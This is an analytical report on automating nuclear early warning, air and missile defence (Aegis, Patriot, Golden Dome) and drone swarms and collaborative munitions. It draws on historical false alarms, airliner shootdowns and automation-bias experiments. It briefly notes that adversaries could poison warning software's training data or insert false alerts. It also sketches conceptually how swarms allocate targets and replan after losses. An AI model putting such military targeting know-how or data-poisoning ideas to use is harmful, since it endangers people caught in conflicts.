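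American warning rules have dealt with crises more crudely. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's finding that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and had high confidence in an attack warning if any two agreed. In a severe crisis the intelligence already pointed to war, so a warning from either satellites or radars was enough. NORAD was also prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it.

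Letting political tension raise the confidence rating of an attack warning is reasonable up to a point, because a crisis does make an attack more likely. But leaders could easily count the crisis twice. A president who hears "high confidence" may not realise that the rating already takes the tension into account, and may add his or her own fear to it. An AI confidence score could cause the same confusion unless its designers show separately what the sensors detected and the probability of attack the software used before adding the sensor data.

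### Two false alarms

On 9 November 1979 a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes this to a technician who put a training tape into the wrong computer. In a memo to President Carter, declassified as part of *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Defence Secretary Harold Brown said only that someone had inadvertently introduced a test scenario, and that NORAD would no longer connect its test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned.

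The operators at NORAD could not tell at once that the attack was false, and they began the procedures for a mass raid. But sensor data also reached the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, by routes that bypassed the faulty display. Within a minute, officers there had noticed contradictions. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars and satellites were working normally, and the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites no launches. According to Brown, a Threat Assessment Conference dismissed the warning in less than six minutes.

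Other accounts are less reassuring. The National Security Archive says the screens showed 1,400 missiles and that after eight minutes NORAD concluded an "attack was underway", which is hard to reconcile with Brown's version. Brown also wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, although fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off. But the Union of Concerned Scientists says missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the records, but he was defending a system he was responsible for.

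The accounts do agree that officers found the error by comparing the display with the sensors behind it. Systems like Pathfinder, which merge many sources into a single picture, could make this check harder. Crews would need to keep direct access to the original data and get enough practice to interpret it.

The 1979 alarm was the most dramatic of a series. According to the National Security Archive, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon had registered an object in space as a submarine-launched missile a month earlier, and officers convened a Threat Assessment Conference. Worn-out computer chips also caused false warnings in this period, as the Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* recounts. On another occasion, sensors correctly detected a missile launch, but early tracking wrongly suggested that two of the missiles might land in an area that included the tip of Oregon. The emergency command aircraft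 began to roll before officers established that both had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east, according to a memo published by the Archive.

The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, when its warning satellites signalled the launch of one American missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction to his superiors. He said he doubted the warning because he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, he did not trust the new satellite system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

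Petrov's job was to report warnings, and he could not order a launch, so The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) probably goes too far when it states that only his doubts stopped a nuclear launch. Barrett and colleagues treat the incident as roughly equivalent to an American Threat Assessment Conference that did not lead to an attack conference. Still, a less sceptical officer would have sent the warning on at a very bad time, less than four weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner. A declassified American report quoted by The World concluded that the United States may have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" in 1983.

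The Soviet software matched light to the pattern of a launch, but it had no information about why or how the United States might attack. Petrov had some, and it led him to the right answer. It could also have misled him, because an enemy who wanted to kill the Soviet leadership before the main attack might have started with only a few missiles. Today's AI could use such reasoning, but it would face the same uncertainty about the enemy's plan.

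### Limits of learned warning

Nobody has ever fired nuclear missiles at another country, so developers have no recordings of the event the software most needs to recognise. They can use space launches, simulations and missile tests instead. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that the Soviet Union carried out about 50 to 60 test launches a year, and that duty officers quickly dismissed most of them because the missiles were heading in a harmless direction. Such tests provide good examples of single missiles in normal conditions, but none of hundreds of missiles rising together while an enemy jams radars and attacks satellites. Mishra and Reiner list the shortage of military data among the factors that could slow the adoption of AI.

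Testing has the same problem. To be 95% confident that a system raises fewer than one false alarm in 100,000 hours, engineers would need about 300,000 hours (34 years) of data without a false alarm. They could save time by replaying old recordings, but almost all of those come from peacetime, and the system matters most in a crisis. Suppose leaders trust a system with a measured rate of one false alarm in 100,000 hours, but jamming and unfamiliar weapons raise the real rate to one in 100 hours. If the prior chance of an attack was 1%, they would be 99.9% confident that an alarm was real when the true probability was 50%.

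An enemy might also try to deceive the software. Hays warns that adversaries could poison the data used to train it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, warns that hackers could insert a false warning and make an innocent country look responsible. A state planning a real attack would instead want its missiles to look harmless. Older systems can be deceived too, but the designers of a machine-learning system may not know which inputs will fool it.

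Requiring two independent detections offers some protection, but only while the detections remain independent. Suppose that a satellite and a radar each give a false alarm in one hour out of 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in only one hour out of a million. If the chance of an attack in any given hour is also one in a million, a joint alarm has about a 50% chance of being real. But if the same AI model interprets both sets of data, and a flaw in it produces false alarms on both in one hour out of 10,000, that chance falls to about 1%, even though the sensors still rely on different physics.

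Shanahan is particularly worried about errors of this kind that begin outside the warning system. An intelligence unit might use AI to judge that a rival is preparing for war, and a warning crew might use that judgement to interpret an ambiguous signal. The two assessments would seem to confirm each other, even if both relied on the same bad data. The officials who brief the president might not know that AI had contributed to either.

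### Estimating the risk of accidental war

The false alarms of 1978 to 1980 prompted several attempts to calculate how likely such alarms were to cause a war. Marsh (1985), in *The probability of accidental nuclear war*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, modelled the American warning sequence. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, applied data on NORAD's false alarms to a superpower crisis. They estimated that about half of all lengthy crises would include a false alarm severe enough to trigger a nuclear attack.

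That figure is based on the assumption that both sides would adopt launch on warning once a crisis began, which Wallace and colleagues thought likely but could not prove. It does not mean that half of such crises would end in war, because leaders might refuse to launch. The estimate also does not cover how often lengthy crises occur.

Barrett and colleagues combined this approach with an estimate of how often crises happen. Their model, like the earlier ones, depends on whether crews can explain an alarm before leaders run out of time to respond. If crews take y minutes on average to explain a false alarm and leaders have w minutes to respond, the chance in the model that the alarm is still unexplained at the deadline is e^(−w/y). For example, if y is one minute, about one false alarm in 1,100 would remain unexplained after seven minutes, but about one in 20 would after three.

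AI that halved y would have the same effect as doubling the time available. With three minutes available, it would cut the share of unexplained alarms to about one in 400. But that share depends on the ratio of w to y, so the whole gain would disappear if a rival deployed missiles that arrived in half the time. The formula also assumes that crews explain most alarms quickly and very few slowly. Barrett and colleagues concede that they based this assumption on mathematical reasoning, not evidence.

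For the rest of the model, they relied on old data and broad ranges. They assumed that false alarms were as common in 2013 as between 1977 and 1983, that the Russian system worked much like the American one, and that a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 was most likely to occur once in fifty years and would last 13 to 30 days. They also assumed that leaders would act on one kind of sensor instead of two during a crisis. They ran the model once assuming that leaders might also launch in calm times, and once assuming that they would not.

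| Assumption about calm times | Median yearly chance of a mistaken launch | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch on a false alarm | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would not launch | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

The ranges are very wide, and they are more informative than the averages. The main reason for caution is that no leader has ever launched on a false alarm, so the rate cannot be measured. Barrett and colleagues know of only one warning that led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear response, when Russia detected a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. For events that have never happened, they first treated every probability from zero to one as equally likely, then adjusted for the known cases. Applied to a single case that ended harmlessly, this method gives an average chance of one in three that the next would end in a launch, which few people would consider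 realistic.

History is a weak check on estimates of the risk of a mistaken launch. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without one rule out, with 95% confidence, a yearly chance above 8%. If the yearly chance had been 2%, the world would have had slightly less than even odds of getting through those years without a mistaken launch. The researchers believe that some of their inputs, such as the chance of a crisis, are probably too high, but that their model also leaves out many ways a war could start.

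Comparisons within the model are more useful than its totals, because the same doubtful assumptions affect both sides of a comparison. Barrett and colleagues tested a scenario in which both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts. False alarms were just as frequent, but leaders had longer to resolve them, and the median yearly risk fell from 0.9% to 0.3%.

They also found that reducing the number of false alarms lowered the risk less than proportionally. This is partly a result of their statistical method, since fewer past alarms meant less evidence that officers handle them safely. But the effect may also be real, because crews who rarely encounter a false alarm get less practice in recognising one.

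### Would better warning make war less likely?

AI could make early warning more accurate, so that fewer false alarms reach leaders and crews explain the remaining ones sooner. Shanahan, who cites Chinese as well as American researchers, reports that many of the experts who fear the effects of AI on nuclear command also see more accurate early warning as a possible source of stability. A government that trusts its sensors to detect an attack also has less reason to treat a long period without alarms as a sign that the enemy has blinded them.

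Unlike most military improvements, better warning can also benefit a rival. A false alarm in either Russia or the United States endangers people in the other country. When the Soviet leadership learned of the 1979 incident, it complained to Washington about the "extreme danger" of false warnings. In security dilemma terms, one state's more accurate sensors can make its rival safer, whereas its interceptors and missiles usually make the rival less safe.

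Critics reply that people would come to depend on the software. Shanahan worries about "false confidence" and about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. A junior officer with three minutes to decide would find it hard to contradict a system that had been right for ten years. Older systems had the opposite problem. After the 1979 alarm, Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, complained that such alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me", as the Union of Concerned Scientists reports. More accurate software would give crews fewer reasons to dismiss an alarm, which would help in a real attack but make a false alarm more dangerous.

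AI that mainly saved time would help less than its advocates hope. Software cannot help a radar detect a missile that is still below its horizon. Cutting a calculation from thirty seconds to two would give the president little extra time, and commanders might use it to prepare a launch. Uses that help crews find a reason to doubt an alarm look safest, such as software that detects a faulty sensor. If the software missed the fault, the crew could still follow its current procedures, provided it had not stopped using them.

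The stabilising case also assumes that governments will not change their launch policies. A state that never fires on warning cannot start a nuclear war because of a false alarm, however poor its sensors are. If its sensors improve so much that its generals propose to rely on them, as may be happening in China, it could become more likely to launch because of a false alarm, even if it has fewer of them.

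## How decision aids work in air and missile defence

Air-defence crews have to decide whether to shoot, sometimes in less time than early-warning crews have to decide whether an alarm is real, and often with airliners in the same airspace. They have relied on decision aids for decades, and the recorded failures of this software include cases in which crews destroyed aircraft that posed no threat.

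### From track to shot

Suppose a ship's radar detects an object 60 kilometres away, approaching at 250 metres a second. It will reach the ship in four minutes, and its speed is typical of both airliners and many cruise missiles.

As in early warning, the software links radar echoes into a numbered track. The crew or the software then has to identify the object as friendly, unknown or hostile. The evidence includes its position, speed, course and radio emissions, and any reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded query that an aircraft's transponder answers automatically. An aircraft that does not reply could be an enemy, or a friend whose transponder has failed.

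In the next step, threat evaluation, the software estimates where the object is heading, how soon it will arrive and how much damage it could do, and ranks it against the other tracks. Weapon assignment then matches interceptors to targets. Depending on the mode, the system fires after a person approves the shot or fires while a person watches. Someone then has to assess whether the interceptor destroyed its target, which can be difficult because debris from a destroyed missile follows much the same path as an intact one. If the crew in this example takes three minutes to identify the object, it has one minute left for everything else, including a second shot if the first misses.

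Weapon assignment is an optimisation problem: given a limited number of interceptors, find the allocation that leaves the least expected damage. If all the interceptors are equally good and each works independently of the others, the expected damage is

D = v₁(1 − p)^n₁ + v₂(1 − p)^n₂ + …

Here v₁ is the damage the first incoming missile would do if it got through, n₁ is the number of interceptors assigned to it, and p is the chance that a single interceptor destroys its target. The software searches for the values of n₁, n₂ and so on that minimise D without using more interceptors than the defender has.

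Suppose a defender has three interceptors, each with a 70% chance of success. One missile is heading for a power station and would do 10 units of damage, and another is heading for an airfield and would do 3. Firing all three interceptors at the first missile leaves an expected damage of 3.27 units, while firing two at the first and one at the second leaves 1.8. But if the second missile would do only 0.8 units of damage, the defender would do best to fire all three at the first and let the second through. In real systems the chance of success differs for every pairing of interceptor and target, and there are too many combinations to check, so the software uses shortcuts that find a good allocation quickly.

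A computer can do the arithmetic much better than a person, but somebody has to set the values of v in advance by deciding how much a city is worth compared with an airfield or a missile base. The formula counts only the damage done by weapons that get through. If the crew or the software has wrongly identified an airliner as a missile, the airliner has a value of v like any other target, and the best allocation will destroy it.

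### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic

Crews of the US Navy's Aegis system, which defends cruisers and destroyers, and the Army's Patriot, which defends places on land, can choose how much of this chain to automate. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) sets out the two systems' modes side by side.

| Level of automation | Aegis | Patriot | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
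| Manual identification | The system shows the tracks | The system shows the tracks | Judge each track and label it |
| Automatic identification | Separate settings query transponders, label tracks and delete false ones | One mode labels the tracks | Decide what to engage |
| Semi-automatic engagement | "Auto SM" picks out threatening tracks and alerts the crew | The system picks out threatening tracks and ranks them | Order each shot |
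| Automatic engagement | "Auto-Special" fires at tracks that meet preset conditions | The system fires at tracks that meet preset conditions | Stop a shot if they object |

In semi-automatic engagement, a human must approve each attack (a human "in the loop"), while in automatic engagement the system attacks unless a human supervisor stops it (a human "on the loop"). The difference can be smaller in practice, because in semi-automatic mode the software has already identified the target, and an operator who has no time to check that identification is relying on the software when approving the attack.

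The two services use similar equipment very differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, on the grounds that a crew facing a ballistic missile has very little time. The Navy assigns several sailors to identify each aircraft and trains them to doubt the equipment. But doubt does not always make a crew cautious. In 1991, three years after an Aegis ship shot down an airliner, a Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might be malfunctioning but still instructed crews who were short of time and had no correct reply that "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

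### Three ways to shoot down the wrong aircraft

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was in a gunfight with Iranian speedboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airport that Iran's military also used. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a Navy historian's account, traces how the crew came to believe the airliner was an F-14 fighter. An operator picked up a military identification (IFF) signal, probably from a fighter on the ground, and attributed it to the airliner. A sailor checked the flight schedule in the dark control room but failed to find the flight.

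The computer then contributed to the mistake. It had merged its own track of the airliner with one from a nearby frigate, USS Sides, and kept the frigate's track number. It gave the airliner's old number, 4474, to an American jet descending towards an aircraft carrier. The airliner was climbing, but when Captain William Rogers asked about track 4474, his crew told him that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

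In the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis had performed as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita go further and state that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian. That is doubtful, because Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify types of aircraft. The system still made it easy for tired or frightened people to draw the wrong conclusion from accurate data. Crowe recommended changes to the displays, including some way to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

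The rules may have mattered as much as either. After an Iraqi jet hit another American ship, USS Stark, in 1987, the Navy told its captains that they could fire without waiting to be shot at. The Vincennes crew had labelled the airliner "unidentified assumed hostile" before anyone called it an F-14. Crowe thought they would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 report, because Rogers had less than five minutes and had to treat any possible enemy as a threat. Crowe was defending the captain, and he placed most of the blame on Iran. But if he was right, correcting the IFF mistake would not have saved the airliner. Rogers had so little time partly because he had taken his ship into Iranian waters, against standing orders.

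Commander David Carlson, on the Sides, had less capable equipment but reached the right conclusion. He noticed that the aircraft was climbing steadily, emitted no fighter radar signals and did not react when he aimed his missile radar at it. According to Cox, he kept his conclusion to himself because he assumed the crew of the Vincennes, with their better radar, knew more than he did.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot air defence system misclassified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Patriot batteries shot down both aircraft, killing three airmen. In some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the shot.

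A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found a chain of human and mechanical failures. Kahn and colleagues report that the board faulted Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software as badly suited to the mission. Air-defence training emphasised drills over judgement, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it. A British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the software's criteria for recognising a radar-homing missile were very broad, because they covered such missiles worldwide, not only those Iraq might have had. The operators did more or less what the Army had taught them, so better operators would not have been enough. The Army needed narrower criteria and a rule that slowed crews down when many friendly aircraft were flying.

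Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 was shot down for different reasons. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American troops in Iraq, its forces were expecting retaliation when a Tor air-defence unit near Tehran fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's civil aviation authority reported in 2021 that the crew had moved the launcher and not realigned it properly, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from Tehran's airport, but because of this error it appeared to be approaching from the south-west. The operator tried to report the target, could not reach the command centre, and fired without the permission that Iran's rules required.

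Iran was investigating its own armed forces, so its account deserves some caution. A Canadian forensic team found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack, but it blamed senior officials as well as the operator, partly because they had left the airspace open to civilian flights. If the Iranian account is correct, people set up a working radar badly, and the operator did not wait for the required approval. Rules that require human approval also depend on a reliable radio link between the operator and the person who gives it.

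More automation could have helped in some of these cases and made others worse. Software that tracked altitude might have warned Rogers that the airliner was climbing. In 2003 the software was wrong, and in 2020 a fully automatic launcher with the same misalignment would have used the same false bearing. Crews can also err by holding fire. In January 2024 an attack drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan, after arriving at the same time as a returning American drone. The defenders fired no interceptor, as Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) recount in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*.

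### How readily people follow a machine

The shootdowns cannot show how common automation bias is, because investigators study only the decisions that ended badly. Experiments can compare people who receive good and bad advice on the same task.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or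 still in testing.

People who knew least about AI changed their answers after about 20% of its recommendations, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people who know a little about AI become overconfident, and that those who learn more come to understand what the software cannot do. The participants' own skill also mattered. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after advice from an AI, compared with 18% for those who got every one right.

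These percentages measure how often people switched, and switching was often right, so they show who relied on AI more but not how often that reliance caused a mistake. The differences are also modest, and the participants were civilians at home with no one's life at risk.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured the mistakes directly. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier survey. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the AI's advice against the picture. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the survey group.

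Those figures understate the problem, because about half of the advice was correct and could not have misled anyone. When the researchers considered only wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, they estimated that the public would follow it 18% of the time and the cadets 8% of the time.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust of AI far more common than excessive trust. This result is probably an artefact, because the number of trials is close to the total number of easy rounds in which participants received AI advice. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with participants who had already answered correctly and so had nothing to change.

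Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' better performance, but they cannot prove it because the cadets were volunteers, answered three years after the public did, and were already much better at the task, with 77% correct during practice against the public's 52%. Experience does not always prevent mistakes. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more likely than novices to miss a problem that the automation had not flagged. Neither aircraft-identification experiment could detect mistakes of that kind.

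A larger difference between these experiments and a real air-defence post is how much experience the operator has with the aid. The participants saw ten aircraft and were told in a sentence how well tested the AI was, whereas a Patriot operator may have watched the system be right for years. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with those whose accuracy varied. If that holds for air defence, better software will make fewer wrong recommendations, but operators will be more likely to accept the ones that remain.

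### Golden Dome's command system

Golden Dome, the American programme to protect the whole country against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles, is the most ambitious plan for automating these decisions. It is meant to connect sensors and interceptors on land, at sea and in orbit, many of which the armed services never designed to work together. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, describes the command system as the key to its success.

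In AFCEA's *Advancing the Golden Dome Shield*, Guetlein lists the system's tasks, which closely follow the chain used on a single ship. The system must gather data from across the country, work out what each threat is and where it is going, choose the best weapon to stop it, and pass that choice to several interceptors. Nine companies are building the software under separate contracts. They decide among themselves who builds each part, demonstrate their progress to Guetlein every Thursday, and can vote to expel a company that does not do its share, although his chief engineer has the final say. Military operators work alongside them and report what needs to change.

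The programme held its first large-scale tests in 2026, one of them in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Guetlein's deputy, said they were designed to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons, over the longest ranges yet. Guetlein called the tests very promising but gave few details, so outsiders cannot judge how well the software assigned interceptors or how much of its work people approved. Gibson planned bigger tests over the following year if Congress funded them. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that in November another deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said work was continuing with funds already committed from the 2026 budget.

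It is not settled how much the system will do without a person. In August 2025 Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, argued that it would have to be fully autonomous (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). Wald, an industry representative quoted by Defense One (2025) that month, wanted to move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" and cut the fire-control crew from a dozen to two. Guetlein was more flexible in September 2026, saying that the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and move towards more automation as the threat accelerated.

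The case for automating missile defence is much stronger for some parts of the system than for others. A space-based interceptor has to reach a missile while its engine is still burning, which for an intercontinental missile takes roughly three to five minutes. If detection and tracking take one minute and the interceptor's flight takes two, a person has at most two minutes to decide, and possibly none. The missile then coasts through space for about twenty minutes, long enough for a crew to approve individual shots at a few warheads, but not at hundreds. The claim that Golden Dome must work at machine speed may therefore be true of interceptors in orbit but not of those in Alaska.

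Gopalaswamy and Dant support the programme but object that Guetlein described a "slider" without explaining who would move it. Someone has to decide that the threat has accelerated, which engagements the software may then handle by itself, and what it should do with a track that could be a launch or debris. A rival might also learn what moves the slider and use that to provoke the system or keep it slow.

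Each way of switching to automatic mode has a drawback. If the president or a senior commander must authorise the switch, they could do so too late to stop a surprise attack. If the software switches when it detects enough missiles, a false alarm could remove human approval just when a person most needs to question the data. Commanders could switch at the start of a crisis, but a crisis could last for weeks, with airliners still flying and satellites still being launched. The crews of the Vincennes and the Tor launcher both mistakenly shot down airliners when they were expecting an attack.

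Gopalaswamy and Dant want the government to write the rules in advance and rehearse them. They cite Israel's Home Front Command, whose sirens can sound within seconds of a radar detection without anyone's approval. Israel has tested those rules against thousands of real launches, which Golden Dome's designers cannot do. A false siren also sends people to a shelter for only a few minutes, so the example is better evidence for automating warnings than for automating shots.

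### Is automated defence harmless?

Many people who would never let software launch a nuclear missile are comfortable with letting it shoot one down. An interceptor destroys a weapon already on its way and usually carries no explosive warhead large enough to hurt anyone on the ground. A false alarm wastes an interceptor, while holding fire against a real attack could lead to the destruction of a city. This argument works well for a Phalanx gun firing at a missile that is skimming towards a warship in empty sea.

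It depends on the target really being an incoming weapon, and the crews in 1988, 2003 and 2020 were wrong about that. They were using defensive systems, and they killed 469 people who were not attacking anyone. An intercontinental missile in mid-flight is hard to confuse with an airliner, so parts of Golden Dome would avoid this danger. Its defences against cruise missiles and drones would still face it, because they would have to work in some of the busiest airspace in the world. The command system could also spread to American forces overseas, according to Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control*, where it would have to recognise other countries' aircraft as well.

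A similar error could cause interceptors in orbit to destroy a space rocket. These interceptors can hit a missile only while its engine is burning, when a missile launch and a space launch can look alike. If a system in automatic mode misclassified a Chinese satellite launch as an attack, it would destroy a Chinese rocket over or near Chinese territory. Beijing might not believe that it was an accident, particularly in a crisis, when the system is most likely to be in automatic mode.

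Some interceptors can also attack satellites. In February 2008 the cruiser USS Lake Erie used its Aegis system and a modified missile-defence interceptor to destroy a failing American spy satellite about 250 kilometres above the Pacific. The main Russian and Chinese warning satellites spend most or all of their time much higher, out of such a weapon's reach, but satellites that take pictures or relay messages often fly low enough to be hit. A rival that lost one could not be sure whether the strike was a mistake, and would have to consider that the United States might be trying to blind it before an attack.

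Even a missile defence that never hit the wrong object could endanger a rival by protecting an attacker from retaliation after a first strike. A system too weak to stop a full attack could still stop the few missiles left after an American strike, a worry familiar from Cold War debates about missile defence. Automation adds to this worry because it could let the defence deal with more surviving missiles at once. It also favours the side that chooses when the war starts, since a government planning a first strike would know roughly when to expect retaliation and could switch its defences to automatic mode beforehand. Russian or Chinese intelligence would therefore have reason to treat such a switch as a possible sign of attack, even if Washington had made it only as a precaution.

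Defences can also reduce the pressure to retaliate quickly. If a shield could reliably stop one or two missiles, a president who received an ambiguous warning of a small attack could rely on the interceptors and wait for better information. That benefit would come mainly from a small shield, and a small attack leaves more time for people to approve interceptor launches. The pressure to automate comes from large attacks, and a shield built to stop those is also most likely to make a rival fear that it could no longer retaliate.

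## How drone swarms and autonomous missile volleys work

Attackers are automating too. A cruise missile of the 1980s could fly more than a thousand kilometres without a pilot, but people chose its target and route before launch, and it could do little if either was wrong. Newer software lets drones and missiles change their plans in flight, so an attacker can do more with the same number of weapons.

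### What autonomy adds

Most drones find their position from satellite signals, which are weak and easy to jam. A weapon can instead estimate its position from its own turns and accelerations, but small errors add up. An error of 1% of the distance flown puts the weapon 500 metres off course after 50 kilometres. Software can correct this by comparing what a camera or radar detects on the ground with a stored map. The American Tomahawk missile did this with ground heights in the 1980s, and cheap cameras and processors now let small drones do something similar.

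Software trained on labelled pictures usually recognises the targets. The software gives each object in view a score, and the weapon attacks if the score passes a threshold. In the most limited version, a person picks the target on a video screen and the software only steers the drone for the last few hundred metres. In the most autonomous version, the software finds its own target within an area, as the Brimstone missile's does.

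Recognising an object is different from judging whether to attack it. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, citing a New York Times report. The drones had no link to their operators, and their software was looking for fuel canisters and had found some near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded near people running for shelter, killing three. Moffett argues that treating every fuel canister as a target is probably a war crime, an objection that would hold even if the drone had flown perfectly.

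Dividing tasks means deciding which weapon attacks which target. If ten drones each choose one of ten targets at random, they attack only about 6.5 different targets on average, because some choose the same one. If they share their choices, they can attack all ten. In one common method, each drone calculates how well placed it is to attack each target and broadcasts the result as a bid, and the drone with the best bid for a target attacks it. The group needs no central computer, so defenders cannot stop it by destroying a leader.

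The last addition is replanning after losses. Suppose the defenders shoot down four of the ten drones, and one of the ten targets is a radar that matters more than the rest. With a fixed plan and one drone per target, the drone assigned to the radar has only a 60% chance of surviving. If the survivors can swap targets, one of them will go to the radar whichever four the defenders destroy. With a fixed plan and the same rate of losses, the attacker would have to assign five drones to the radar to be about 99% sure that at least one reaches it.

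### Swarms and crowds

In a drone swarm, the drones share information and divide tasks among themselves. A practical test is to remove one drone and see whether the others change what they do. A large number of drones is not necessarily a swarm. Chinese companies have flown more than 10,000 drones at once in light shows, but each followed a route a computer had planned in advance. Iran fired thousands of cheap drones in its 2026 war with the United States and Israel, and most flew to preset coordinates.

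By that test, swarms are still rare outside demonstrations. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment said he could not point to a true AI-enabled swarm anywhere in the world, speaking in the Council on Foreign Relations panel *AI, Drones, and the Iran War* more than three months into that war. He said one operator in Ukraine might control five or perhaps ten drones at once, but he did not count that as a swarm. Senator Mark Kelly, however, said in a hearing that LUCAS, a cheap American attack drone used against Iran, had documented autonomous anti-jamming and, he believed, "some swarming capability", according to a transcript published by Capitol Releases.

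Demonstrations of drone swarms vary in how much they prove. In October 2016 three American jets released 103 small Perdix drones over California, and the Pentagon reported that the drones made decisions collectively and adjusted to one another. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group announced a flight of 119 drones in 2017, and in 2020 it showed a video of drones launched from tubes on a truck. The video is good evidence that the launcher works, but not that the drones shared targets. The best Chinese evidence comes from civilian researchers at Zhejiang University, who described in Science Robotics in 2022 how ten palm-sized drones had flown through a bamboo forest without satellite navigation or outside computers. Other engineers could examine their method, but the test didn't include attempts to jam the drones or shoot them down.

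### Missiles that share data

An autonomous missile volley is a group of missiles that exchange data in flight and adjust their routes or targets without human direction. The idea is older than modern AI. According to Russian accounts, the Soviet Granit anti-ship missile attacked in groups in which one missile climbed to find ships and sent their positions to the others, which flew low to avoid radar. If defenders destroyed the high missile, another would take its place. These accounts come from the country that built the missile, and no fleet has faced a Granit volley in war.

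Golden Horde, a US Air Force research programme, fitted small glide bombs with a radio, a sensor for homing in on GPS jammers and a processor. Before the flight, a planner loaded rules about what the bombs could attack and a "playbook" of group behaviours. Each play gave every bomb a role, as in American football. The bombs could switch between plays when preset conditions arose but could not invent new ones.

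In the first test, in December 2020, an F-16 dropped two of the bombs. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first collaborative weapon technologies* (2021) reports that the bombs contacted each other, detected a jammer, determined from their rules that it was not a top-priority target, and identified the two that were. But the software had not loaded properly, so the new target locations never reached the navigation system, and the bombs hit a preset failsafe point.

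The final test, in May 2021, went better. Two F-16s dropped six bombs, which formed a network with one another and with a ground station. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021), the bombs accepted a new high-priority target from the ground while in flight, and two struck a single target at the same time. Arriving together helps to saturate a defence, because a launcher that needs 15 seconds per shot could engage six bombs spread over two minutes but not six at once. The laboratory's accounts do not mention anyone shooting at the bombs or jamming the radio links between them.

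The Air Force dropped a planned test in which Golden Horde bombs would have worked with decoys that imitate aircraft, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Air Force Considering New Vanguard Programs*. In June 2021 Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that the Air Force would not buy Golden Horde, but would use its models in virtual experiments to find out what such weapons could gain. A senior official later told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the technology would join a formal procurement programme in 2023.

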